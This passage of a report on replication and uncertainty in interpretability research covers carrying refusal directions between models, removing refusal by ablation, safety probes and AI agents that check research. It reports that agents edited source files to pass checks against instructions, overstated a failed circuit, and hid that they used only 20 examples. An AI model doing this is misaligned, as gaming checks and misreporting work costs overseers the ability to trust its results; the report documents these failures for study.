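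Both descriptions can be right, because the networks combine the two numbers differently but narrow down the answer in the same way. A researcher who claims that a mechanism recurs therefore has to state the level of abstraction in advance, since a sufficiently abstract description will fit any network that gets the answer right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to compare models without first describing their algorithms. The method treats two algorithms as equivalent if the ways networks can implement them are equivalent.

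### Carrying a refusal direction to another model

Another approach is to test whether a finding from one model holds in a second. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with refusal directions, which are steering vectors that make a chat model decline a request. They used 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

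For each source model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones. The resulting direction has no meaning in another model, whose activations have different axes and often a different number of dimensions. They therefore ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the target model's activations from the source's. They passed the source's direction through this map, added the result to the target's activations, and counted how many harmless requests the target refused.

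They compared the effect with that of the target's own refusal direction:

recovery = (E_carried − E_0)/(E_own − E_0)

E_carried and E_own are the refusal rates with the carried direction and the model's own direction, and E_0 is the rate with neither. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests with neither direction, 80% with its own and 44% with the carried one, recovery is (44 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 54%.

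That was also the average result for a map fitted on ordinary questions. Adding a few relevant prompts made a large difference:

| Direction and map | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, map fitted on mathematics problems | 2% | 0% to 3% |
| Refusal direction, map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 37% to 70% |
| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% | 99% to 107% |
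| The same, plus 256 of each | 102% | 99% to 106% |
| Random source direction, map fitted on ordinary questions | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| Random direction in the target | 1% | −1% to 1% |

The random directions had the same strength as the real ones, so they show that the refusals did not come simply from disturbing the target's activations. This control matters because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, in an earlier study of a misalignment direction, random directions changed behaviour about as much as the mapped one.

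The 102% means the carried direction caused slightly more refusals than the target's own direction at the chosen strength. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95% in a test with one seed. With the added requests, recovery was the same within families as between them.

The intervals come from resampling whole models and are two to three times wider than intervals from resampling pairs.

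Armstrong and colleagues use a short proof to explain why the prompts matter. A map can transfer a direction only if its training data vary along that direction. Mathematics problems do not differ in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them cannot learn where the target model represents harmfulness.

### What a fitted map tests

These results are less clear evidence about mechanisms. The original claim might be that a particular direction controls refusal in model A, and that model B works the same way. Fitting a map tests the weaker claim that some linear function turns A's direction into one that works in B. This claim is weaker because the researcher chooses the function using data from both models.

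The weakness is greatest for the map with the best score. When its training data include harmful and harmless requests, fitting tends to produce a map that sends each kind to where B represents it. The map then sends the difference between the two kinds in A close to their difference in B, which is how B's refusal direction is defined. This could happen even if A separated the two kinds of request without using the distinction to refuse.

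Mistral-7B provides a partial test. It refused only 9% of harmful requests, and its own direction raised its refusals of harmless ones to only 20%. Armstrong and colleagues excluded it as a target but kept it as a source. With 16 requests of each kind in the map, 97% of their 500 runs had a recovery of at least 80%. Mistral supplied the direction in 50 of the 500 runs, so about 35 of those 50 must have succeeded even if they included every failure. A source therefore doesn't need a strong refusal mechanism to provide a direction that works in other models.

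The 54% from ordinary questions is in one respect better evidence of a shared structure, because that map was fitted without the refusal task prompts. The published control used only the general map, so a useful further control would pass random source directions through the map fitted with harmful requests.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that transferring a refusal direction from one model to another saves no work, since computing it directly in the target model from the same 16 requests of each kind gave 97% recovery. They interpret the transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The experiments show that directions related to harmfulness can cause refusal in many models, and that a linear map can connect them. They do not test whether the same kinds of heads compute those directions, and Armstrong and colleagues say they have not tried to transfer circuits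 or sparse autoencoder features.

### How many models are enough

Suppose a mechanism occurs in a share f of all the training runs that a recipe could produce. The probability of finding it in all of k independent runs is f^k. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

f^k = 0.05, so f = 0.05^(1/k)

| Models examined, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its frequency |
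|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Finding a mechanism in one model rules out only the possibility that it occurs in fewer than 5% of runs, and only if the researcher specified the mechanism before examining that model. If they discovered it in GPT-2 small and then found it in four other models, k is 4, because the mechanism was certain to appear in the model used to define it. The lower bound on its frequency is then 47%.

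Mixed results give even less precise estimates. If the key head were in layer 3 in five of nine seeds, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the frequency of layer 3 would be 21% to 86%. Nine seeds would be enough to show that the layer varies, but too few to show which layer is more common.

### Public models are not independent draws

The bound applies to independent draws from a defined population. Different seeds of Pythia-14M nearly meet this condition if the population is every run of the same recipe. Public models from different developers cover a wider range, but they are not independent. Developers train on overlapping web text and adopt one another's architectures and training methods. Some start from another developer's published weights or use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Trott adds that research and commercial interests determine which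 models exist, so even a random choice among them would not represent all possible models.

Shared weights are the easiest kind of dependence between models to detect. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. The tests identified every non-independent pair among the 210 pairs of 21 public models, and they still worked when one model had been extensively fine-tuned. But two models that started from independent weights may not provide independent evidence, because one can be distilled from the other or both can learn from the same text.

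Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in nine out of nine public models: three base models and two fine-tuned versions of each. Counting all nine as independent gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 72% on the share of models that have the mechanism. Counting only the three separate training runs lowers the bound to 37%, and even this is too high if the mechanism appeared because the three runs used similar data.

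The refusal experiments have the same problem. With the added requests, average recovery was at least 97% in all ten target models, which gives a lower bound of 74% if the models are independent. But the models come from only four families, and counting families instead gives a bound of 47%. Armstrong and colleagues also included a target only if its own refusal direction worked, so neither figure estimates how common working refusal directions are among chat models.

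### Auditing a single model

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a finding holds in other training runs. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed system has a hidden mechanism needs evidence about that system, whether or not a retrained copy would have the same mechanism. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. An auditor may need to find those details.

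He and colleagues show how precise a claim about one model can be. In each of five chat models, they searched for a direction whose removal would stop the model from refusing harmful requests. They registered the claim, then tested it on newly drawn requests until the evidence met a preset standard, which took only 120 to 200 requests per model. The models had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the removal, and afterward none refused more than 1.4% of 572. Each result holds for its own model and for requests like those tested, and does not depend on any assumption about the other four models.

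Such an audit covers one set of weights. If mechanisms did not generalise, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", according to an earlier essay quoted by Trott. Automated searches make it easier to repeat an audit after each update, but somebody still has to run the search and check its results on the new weights.

An audit can also depend on other models indirectly. If a developer has validated a deception probe only on small public models, an auditor who uses it on a deployed system assumes that it works there too. The auditor can avoid that assumption by testing the probe on the deployed system, using examples with known answers.

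## How interpretability papers report uncertainty

Readers can judge how much a result might vary only if the paper states what the researchers varied and what they held constant. No one seems to have published a count of how often interpretability papers report intervals, random seeds or statistical tests. The closest evidence comes from neighbouring fields and from small audits of interpretability research.

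### What the available counts show

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure includes papers that gave only error bars, so the share that ran statistical tests may be lower.

*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which a language model extracted information from 3,575 papers on genomics and related topics. Of these papers, 86% used only one interpretability method. Most described only one to three cases in which the explanation agreed with known biology, and typically did not report whether other cases had failed. One of the three researchers checked 100 papers and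 agreed with 98% of the extracted information. But the search terms included "attention mechanism", so some of the papers may use attention only to make predictions. The survey did not count intervals, seeds or tests.

Relying on one method matters because different methods give different results. Zhou, Huang and Li compared five methods for scoring the importance of each position in a DNA sequence, using models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The average rank correlation between the scores was below 0.4 for every pair of methods.

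The closest study of interpretability papers themselves is a pilot in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, which examined the wording of claims in 50 papers. A language model with human oversight compared each claim with the method behind it. A typical mismatch is a claim that a model "encodes" information, based on a probe that shows only that the information is present. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording was stronger than the method allowed (95% interval 44% to 63%, from resampling whole papers).

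The interval does not account for variation between annotators. When seven language models classified the same claims with the same instructions, the rate of overstatement ranged from 34% to 66%. The pilot did not record whether the papers had error bars.

Two audits looked at what well-known papers disclose. One, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), examined ten papers, including the indirect object identification study by Wang and colleagues. It found that three papers included a partial sensitivity analysis, which checks how conclusions change when an assumption fails, and that the other seven included none. One person coded the papers, which were not a random sample. The audit also describes Wang and colleagues as patching 10 attention heads, although their circuit has 26, so its details need checking.

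In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) audited five papers that ablate single sparse autoencoder features. A feature can be active on hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually measure its effect where it is most active. In the sections reviewed, four of the papers did not state the token position at which the effect was measured, and the fifth used one hand-picked token. The audit covers only what the papers state, so some researchers may have controlled for position without reporting it.

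The omission can change a comparison. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same initial weights, so each feature started with the same direction in all six. In Gemma-2-2B, any two autoencoders' versions of a feature were most active on the same token for only 14% of features. Apparent differences between the autoencoders in a feature's effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance when Noël selected tokens separately for each autoencoder, and for almost none when all six were measured at the same tokens.

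Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reruns the code behind interpretability projects and checks the results. In the 30 projects they tested, the most common consistency failure was missing evidence of statistical significance. AI agents had written 20 of the projects, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs, so the results do not show how common the problem is in published papers.

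One of the agent-written projects shows why a paper has to state its sample size. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but Bai and colleagues got about 0.72 in every rerun. The agent had calculated its figure on only a subset of the examples.

### Nine studies compared

The table lists an illustrative sample of nine studies from 2025 and 2026. Most were designed to test reliability, so they probably report more about variation than a typical interpretability paper does.

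| Study | What the researchers varied | What n counts | Spread shown | Models | Second baseline or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani, circuits | Prompts, tasks, scoring method | 200 test prompts per task | 95% interval | 5 | Mean ablation as well as zero |
| Méloux and colleagues, circuits | Prompt samples, wording, settings | 100 resampled datasets | Average overlap and variation in error | 3 | Mean as well as counterfactual |
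| Noël, autoencoder features | Token position, training choices | 93 features in one model, 53 in the other | 95% bootstrap interval over features | 2 | None for the ablation value |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, autoencoder features | Initial weights of the autoencoder | 96 autoencoders | Share of autoencoders with each feature | 1 | Randomised model weights |
| Khatri, probes | Batch size, number format | Verdicts on test texts | Average and largest change | 3 | No ablation |
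| Méloux and colleagues' dead-salmon study, probes | Weights of the model | 20 randomised copies | p-value | 1 in this test | Randomised model weights |
| Nadaf, steering | Prompts, 3 fine-tuning seeds | 83 distinct prompts | 95% interval by prompt | 1 | Random directions |
| Armstrong and colleagues, steering | Source and target models | Models | 95% interval from resampling models | 11 | Random directions |
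| Trott, attention heads | Training seed, model size | 9 runs of each size | Intervals based on the standard error | 4 sizes, 36 runs | No ablation |

Four of the studies report a 95% interval, but one interval describes variation between features, another between prompts and another between models. Only Trott compared several training runs of the same recipe. Nadaf states in the abstract that all the measurements come from one model.

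Barez and colleagues describe an attribution graph as a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their influence on each other. A single graph is therefore a sample of one prompt, and it provides no error bar for a claim about a behaviour. A researcher can draw graphs for a random sample of prompts and report how many contain the same path. If eight of ten do, the 95% interval for the path's frequency is 44% to 97%. The features come from a separately trained network that imitates the model's MLP blocks, so the path may also depend on that network's seed.

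### What an error bar means

Suppose a researcher ablates one autoencoder feature on 100 independent prompts. The logit difference falls by 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The researcher then trains four more autoencoders and ablates the matching feature in each. Across all five autoencoders, the average drop ranges from 0.35 to 0.62. All four error bars below could appear on the same chart.

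| Error bar | Value | Question it answers | Question readers may think it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across prompts | 0.50 ± 0.40 | How much does the effect differ between prompts? | How precisely do we know the average? |
| Standard error | 0.50 ± 0.04 | How much would the average vary between samples of 100 prompts? | Where does the true average almost certainly lie? |
| 95% bootstrap interval over prompts | 0.42 to 0.58 | Which averages are compatible with this sample of prompts? | Would the result hold with another baseline, tool or model? |
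| Range over five tool seeds | 0.35 to 0.62 | How far apart were these five results? | Where will the next result fall? |

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors, for error bars*, Arawjo argues that developers mislead readers by plotting one standard error on each side of the mean. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of including the true value, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does. A 95% interval is about twice as wide in large samples.

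Comparing two error bars by eye is unreliable, even when they show 95% intervals. If two independent estimates have equally long bars that just touch, the p-value for their difference is about 0.006 when the bars show 95% intervals and about 0.16 when they show standard errors.

Interpretability researchers often measure two components on the same prompts, which makes separate error bars even less informative. Suppose two features have average effects of 0.50 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.04. If the measurements were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be 0.10 ± 0.11. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.04 × √(2 × 0.2), or 0.025, and the interval is 0.10 ± 0.05. The paper should report the interval for the difference, because readers cannot calculate it from the two error bars.

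With few seeds, a new result often falls outside the range of the earlier ones. The chance is 2/(k + 1) after k seeds, which is 1/2 after three and 1/3 after five. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate, and the interval for the mean extends about 2.5 estimated standard deviations on each side.

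NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist to state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. An answer can still be ambiguous. Trott refers to "confidence intervals reflecting the standard error", which could mean one standard error or a 95% interval. "Bootstrap" alone is also ambiguous, because the procedure can produce either. *Mechanist* (2026), which tests AI systems on reproducing interpretability papers, is clearer. It labels its points as means over 16 papers and its bars as 95% percentile bootstrap intervals from 4,000 resamples.

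An interval does not include uncertainty from a choice that the researcher held constant, however the interval is labelled. Noël compared the effects of rarely active features in a trained autoencoder with those in a random control. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the control features (interval 0.46 to 0.96) when measured by the raw change in the model's output. The ratio was 1.69 (interval 1.17 to 2.50) when each effect was divided by the size of the change to the activation. Both intervals exclude 1, but they support opposite conclusions about the same features.

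### What stability scores measure

In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues propose stability as one of five standards for evaluating interpretability methods. The other four are whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. They suggest three formulas for stability:

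- Seed stability is the average similarity between the results for every pair of seeds.
- Hyperparameter sensitivity is (highest result − lowest result)/(average result) over a set of reasonable settings.
- Paraphrase consistency is 1 − Var(s)/E[s²], where s is the effect of a component on different paraphrases of one prompt. The researcher then averages the score over prompts.

The same seed stability score can describe very different situations. Suppose four of five autoencoders contain exactly the same features and the fifth shares none of them. Six of the ten pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the score is 0.6. The score would also be 0.6 if every pair shared 60% of their features. A circuit search with no random step would score 1 on a fixed dataset, even if new prompts gave a different circuit.

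Hyperparameter sensitivity depends on which settings the researcher includes. In the earlier invented example, ablating a head lowered the logit difference by 1.2 with a counterfactual baseline, 0.9 with a mean baseline and 2.6 with a zero baseline. The sensitivity is (2.6 − 0.9)/1.57, or about 1.1. Leaving out the zero baseline reduces it to 0.3/1.05, or about 0.29. The formula also combines settings that change the question, such as the baseline, with settings that affect only the accuracy of an approximation. If the effect is positive under some settings and negative under others, the average can be close to zero, which makes the sensitivity very large.

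Paraphrase consistency doesn't measure the size or sign of an effect. If two paraphrases give effects of 1.5 and 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the average square is 1.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. Effects of 0.015 and 0.005 give the same score. A component that raises the output by 1 on every paraphrase of one prompt and lowers it by 1 on every paraphrase of another scores 1, although its average effect across the two prompts is zero.

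If a component has no real effect and its measured effects are independent noise centred on zero, its expected score with K paraphrases is 1/K. With two paraphrases, it would score 0.5 on average, so a paper has to report K.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may be equally valid and that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. The caveat about thresholds also applies to the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose for circuit overlap. They advise researchers to test whether key claims hold across different seeds, settings and paraphrases, and to report both robust and fragile findings. A paper can do this by giving the result for each source of variation separately, in the original units, and adding a score only as a summary.

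### A model results paragraph

The earlier example of a head tested on ten templates shows how much a few sentences can add. A paper that reports only the naive interval might say:

> Ablating head H lowered the logit difference by 0.10 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12, n = 1,000). Head H therefore contributes to indirect object identification.

A fuller version, with further invented results, might say:

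> In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of head H with its counterfactual mean lowered the logit difference by 0.10 on average over 1,000 prompts (ten templates with 100 sets of names each). The 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.12 for sentences from these ten templates, with the prompt as the unit, and −0.04 to 0.24 for the task in any wording, with the template as the unit (n = 10). The data therefore do not show that H helps on average beyond these templates. Template averages range from −0.21 to 0.42, and seven of the ten are positive. With the template as the unit, the average fall was 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) under ordinary mean ablation and 0.17 (−0.06 to 0.40) under zero ablation. All runs used float32, and changing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the average by less than 0.001. The experiment used no trained measuring tool, so there are no tool seeds to report. The results come from one training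 run of one model and provide no interval for other models.

The fuller version gives readers a reason to look at the templates, since the head seems to help in some and hurt in others. If the study had used an autoencoder feature, the researcher would instead use the sentence about tools to report how many autoencoders they trained and how many of them the feature recurred in.

The longer paragraph may be too much for an abstract, which can give the scope in one clause, such as "on ten sentence templates in GPT-2 small", with the rest in the results section.

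### What better reporting costs

Many of the items in the model paragraph need no new experiment, though researchers may still object that doing all this takes too much time and compute. Barez and colleagues accept that applying their full framework could require too many resources for large studies. The main experiment in the example takes 2,000 model runs, because the researcher runs each prompt once unchanged and once with the head ablated.

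| Item | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Scope, unit, number of templates, number format, number of models | A few sentences |
| Interval by template, average for each template, spread across prompts | A short calculation on saved results |
| One more ablation baseline | 1,000 model runs |
| A repeat at another batch size or in another number format | 2,000 model runs |
| Ten new templates with 100 prompts each | Writing the templates, then 2,000 model runs |
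| New seeds for a probe | Usually a quick refit on saved activations |
| New seeds for a sparse autoencoder | Training more autoencoders |
| New seeds for the language model | Training from scratch, unless someone has published other runs |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, sets a similar minimum for reporting: the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, the tuning procedure and the code. It notes that an appendix on reproducibility "costs little after the fact". The calculations take little work only if the researcher has saved the result for each prompt, labelled with its template. A researcher who kept only the overall average has to run the experiment again.

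A few thousand runs of GPT-2 small take minutes on an ordinary GPU, but the same checks take much longer on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or in a circuit search that patches every connection separately. In those cases, the researcher can repeat only the main result with a second baseline and check the number format on a sample of prompts.

Modest extra computation can overturn a finding. Noël withdrew five claims during the project, and reports that proposed mechanisms that had held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384, although each had been statistically significant. Noël also trained six small-scale autoencoders for each model in about four hours on one consumer GPU. Each was trained on 12 million tokens, while those Google released for the same model family were trained on billions. Many academic groups cannot repeat training at that larger scale for several seeds.

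Retraining the language model usually takes the most computation. Researchers who study Pythia can use the additional runs that van der Wal and colleagues produced, but most large models have only one training run. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on models with published weights, points to an option that needs no computation. Researchers can state that a result comes from a single run, so that readers know nobody measured the spread.

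## What counts as an independent replication

A second study checks only the parts of the original that it changes. If it reuses the same code, prompts and model, it also reuses any errors in them, so its results will match the first study's whether or not the claim is true.

### What each kind of repeat can detect

Each repeat in the table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the study as it was.

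| What the second team does | Error this could expose | Error this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the code | Missing files, unreported settings, misreported numbers | A bug in the code |
| Rewrites the code from the paper's description | Bugs and undocumented choices | A design flaw that the description contains |
| Uses new prompts | A result that depended on the original sample | An artefact of the method |
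| Uses a different method | An artefact of the original method | A flaw in the prompts that affects both methods |
| Uses a new training run | An accident of one random seed | Dependence on the training data or recipe |
| Uses a new model family | Dependence on one recipe | A flaw in the prompts or labels |

The replications in the earlier rows are still needed after those in the later rows, because a team that reuses the original prompts on a new model family can miss a flaw that new prompts would have revealed in the first model.

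Rerunning code is the narrowest check. Khatri retrained and retested every probe in the batch-size study on the same stored activations, with the same seed. Both performance measures were identical in all 7,776 combinations of probe and test condition. This rules out hidden randomness in the probe training, but not variation between seeds.

Sometimes even a rerun is impossible. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited probes for harmful requests and unsafe responses in four model families. They no longer have the exact mixture of training prompts or the dataset versions from their earlier experiments, so nobody can rebuild those training sets exactly.

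Rewriting the code can expose more, but a failure is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues wrote their own version of N-GLARE, a method that evaluates a model's safety from its activations. In four tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.24 to 0.53, below their threshold of 0.70. AUROC is the probability that the method scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The new code may contain a mistake, or the method may not work. N-GLARE was also designed to evaluate whole models, whereas these tests measured how well it separates examples within one model. A second team can narrow down the cause by running both versions on the same example and comparing the intermediate results.

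New prompts can differ from the old ones by a little or a lot. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applies a demanding version of this test to three model families, holding out each of 13 benchmarks of harmful requests and attacks in turn. A probe therefore cannot succeed by learning the style of the benchmark it will face. However, all 13 tests share a single pool of harmless prompts, so an oddity in that pool would affect every result.

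Translation is a smaller change. In a five-week project in early 2026, Wiryadi took probes that detect high-stakes conversations and tested them, without retraining, on Indonesian translations of the evaluation prompts. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 in Gemma 3 12B, so the probes did not depend heavily on English wording. But a translation keeps the situation and the label, so this test would not reveal wrong labels or reliance on a shortcut such as conversation length.

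Replicating a result with a different method is most informative when that method could easily have disagreed. Li and colleagues compared three ways of measuring how strongly an intervention affects each prompt: steering along a probe's direction, attribution patching, and distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to intervene on. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair. Attribution patching missed this threshold in all four families, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.05. The other two methods correlated at 0.44 to 0.80, but both intervene along a single direction, so they could share an artefact. The results do not show which method is wrong, and the methods may be measuring different quantities.

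### Independent people and independent evidence

It helps to have a second team run the replication, because they have less reason to protect the original result and may notice choices that the first team took for granted. But a second team does not ensure independent evidence, because both teams can make the same mistake if they use the same software library, prompt generator or judging model.

Li and colleagues found two such flaws in their own earlier tests. The prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test sets. An outside team using the same data would have inherited both flaws. Li and colleagues then ran a separate study with consistent numbering and no exact repeats between the sets. New probes predicted from the prompt alone whether the model's response would be unsafe, with AUROCs of 0.983 in Llama, 0.938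 in Gemma, 0.899 in Mistral and 0.889 in Qwen3. This study is better evidence than an outside rerun of the flawed tests would have been, even though the same team ran it. But it also used different probes and labels, so comparing the old and new scores would not show how much the flaws had affected the earlier results.

Replications can also depend on each other through their judges, because most of these tests use a language model to decide whether a response counts as unsafe. When Li and colleagues evaluated one judge, they excluded its vote from the labels, but an error common to all the judges would remain. On tests of sycophancy, two general-purpose models agreed well as judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Llama Guard, a model that specialises in safety classification, had kappas of only 0.24 and 0.28 with them. Two teams that each used one of the general-purpose judges could therefore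 confirm each other's results even if both judges were wrong, while a team using Llama Guard might reach a different conclusion.

Even agreement between model families can come from a flaw in the probes used on all of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security* (2025) that probes for harmful requests learned superficial patterns and performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, activations for harmful datasets clustered with those for cleaned versions with a different meaning. The models classified the prompts accurately when asked directly, so the weakness was in the probes. A researcher who tested the three families only on familiar data could have reported three successes.

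Training data can also connect models from different developers. The research post *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models, which have not had chat training, refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction mediated refusal before and after chat training.

These two successes may not be independent, because both base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT answers on the web. To address this, the post also reports results for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT. Unlike the earlier results, these did not suggest that chat training simply reinforces an existing mechanism. LLaMA 1 7B differs from the other models in many ways, so this test cannot show that ChatGPT's answers caused the difference. It was still more useful than testing another recent model, because it removed a specific source of dependence.

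A replication report can make such dependence visible by listing what the two studies share, including authors, code libraries, prompts, judges and weights.

### AI agents that rerun interpretability research

Reviewers rarely have time to run another team's code. Bai and colleagues built their system of AI agents, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, to do this work. It receives a project's plan, report, code and data, and completes yes-or-no checklists in three areas:

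- For coherence, agents compare the conclusions with the recorded results and the plan with the code.
- For reproducibility, agents run the code, then redo the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report. A separate agent compares the results.
- For generalisation, an agent tests the finding on a new model, new data or a related task, with up to three attempts to find a suitable one.

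Human researchers did ten of the 30 test projects. AI agents did the other 20, trying to replicate known findings in ten and studying open questions in ten. Three of the paper's authors assessed the projects with the same checklists as the system, which agreed with them on more than 80% of the judgements. The system found 67 of the 87 failures they identified and 51 they missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues stopped the system's agents from running or seeing the code. The human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

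Only one person reviewed each project, so there is no figure for how often two human reviewers would have agreed. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether 80% is close to the best possible result.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This figure overstates the problem, because the checks penalise repeated blocks of code and the AI researchers often corrected an early error in a later step. Other failures were more serious. A human-written project on removing concepts from a model lacked the code for its probe analysis and its tests against attacks. An agent trying to replicate the indirect object identification circuit proposed a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, yet concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Another agent proposed a circuit whose ablation had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation.

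The human reviewers also found 20 problems that the system missed. In one project, the report presented a neuron's effect as an average over the whole task, but the number came from a single translation task. In such a case, the code can run without errors even though the report misdescribes what the code calculated.

Rerunning an experiment with the same AI model in a new session, as Bai and colleagues do, is not fully independent, because the model may repeat its earlier mistakes. The model may also remember the published conclusion of a famous study, so they withhold the report and check for outside information. In early runs, an agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated this, and the system now restricts file access and monitors changes. A replicator that can alter the original code needs these controls,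 because otherwise nobody knows which version it tested.

### A correlation of 0.66 that came back as 0.72

In one agent-written project, the agent studied how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66, which measured how well a circuit reproduced the model's logits. A repeat of the work produced an overlapping circuit and a correlation of 0.72. Whether that difference matters depends on how many prompts each run used and whether the prompts were the same.

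Suppose both sides had drawn fresh, independent prompts and calculated the correlation across them. A standard test compares two correlations r₁ and r₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ prompts:

z = (artanh r₂ − artanh r₁)/√(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

The inverse hyperbolic tangent (artanh) stretches the scale so that the sampling error depends almost entirely on the sample size. It turns 0.66 into 0.793 and 0.72 into 0.908, a difference of 0.115.

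| Fresh prompts on each side | Standard error of the difference | z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.144 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 2.6 | 0.01 |

With 100 prompts on each side, a gap this large would occur by chance about 42% of the time. With 1,000 on each side, it would occur about 1% of the time, so the second team should look for a difference in the prompts or the procedure.

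If both sides had used the same prompts, the test would not apply. A gap of 0.06 is far too large to come from rounding, so it would mean the procedures differed, even with only 20 prompts.

The instructions called for the full dataset, so a faithful repeat should have matched the original. But the agent had used only the first 20 examples, without disclosing it. If those 20 were independent draws, a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.85, so 0.72 would be unsurprising. Sampling could therefore explain the size of the gap, but the original report still misstated what was measured.

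The repeat also gave a better result than the original, so the project would have passed under a rule that counted any correlation of at least 0.66 as a success, and the undisclosed choice would have gone unnoticed.

### Safety probes across model families

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) is a natural candidate for replication because its evidence comes from one model. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to detect harmful content from the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On three benchmarks, the probes had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% (F1 combines the share of harmful examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are harmful). The paper lists the lack of validation in other models as a limitation.

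In August 2026, Khatri and Dun Li Chan published *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?*, a reproducibility study of such probes across model families. According to Li and colleagues, it tested the classification of harmful prompts and the consistency of the extracted activations. In the study, changing the batch size had little effect on activations from prompts.

Khatri later confirmed this with new prompts and tasks, but Khatri worked on both studies, so the second study's evidence is more independent of the first than its researchers are. The result also concerns the measurement procedure. A reliable probe requires stable activations, but stable activations do not show that the probe detects harm.

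Other work gives mixed evidence on detection itself. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, froze them and tested them on prompts from an outside source. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. These results are better than those *False Sense of Security* reports for unfamiliar prompts, which were poor. The two studies used different prompts and probes, so both can be right, and neither shows whether such probes transfer in general.

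A replication also has to test the same outcome as the original claim. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asked Llama for a graphic description of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses gave 0.069. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful and the refusal was safe. Replicating the request probe's result, however many times, would not show whether anyone can predict what the model will do.

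### Setting the criterion of success beforehand

Two teams can look at the same pair of results and disagree about whether the replication succeeded. Suppose one team ablates a head on 100 prompts and finds that the logit difference falls by 0.50 on average, with a standard error of 0.04. A second team ablates the same head on 100 new prompts and finds an average fall of 0.36, with the same standard error.

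| Criterion | What the second team has to find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | An effect clearly above zero | Success, since 0.36 is nine standard errors above zero |
| Effect within a stated range | A fall between 0.40 and 0.60 | Failure |
| Same functional role | The head copies the right name to the output | Unknown without another experiment |

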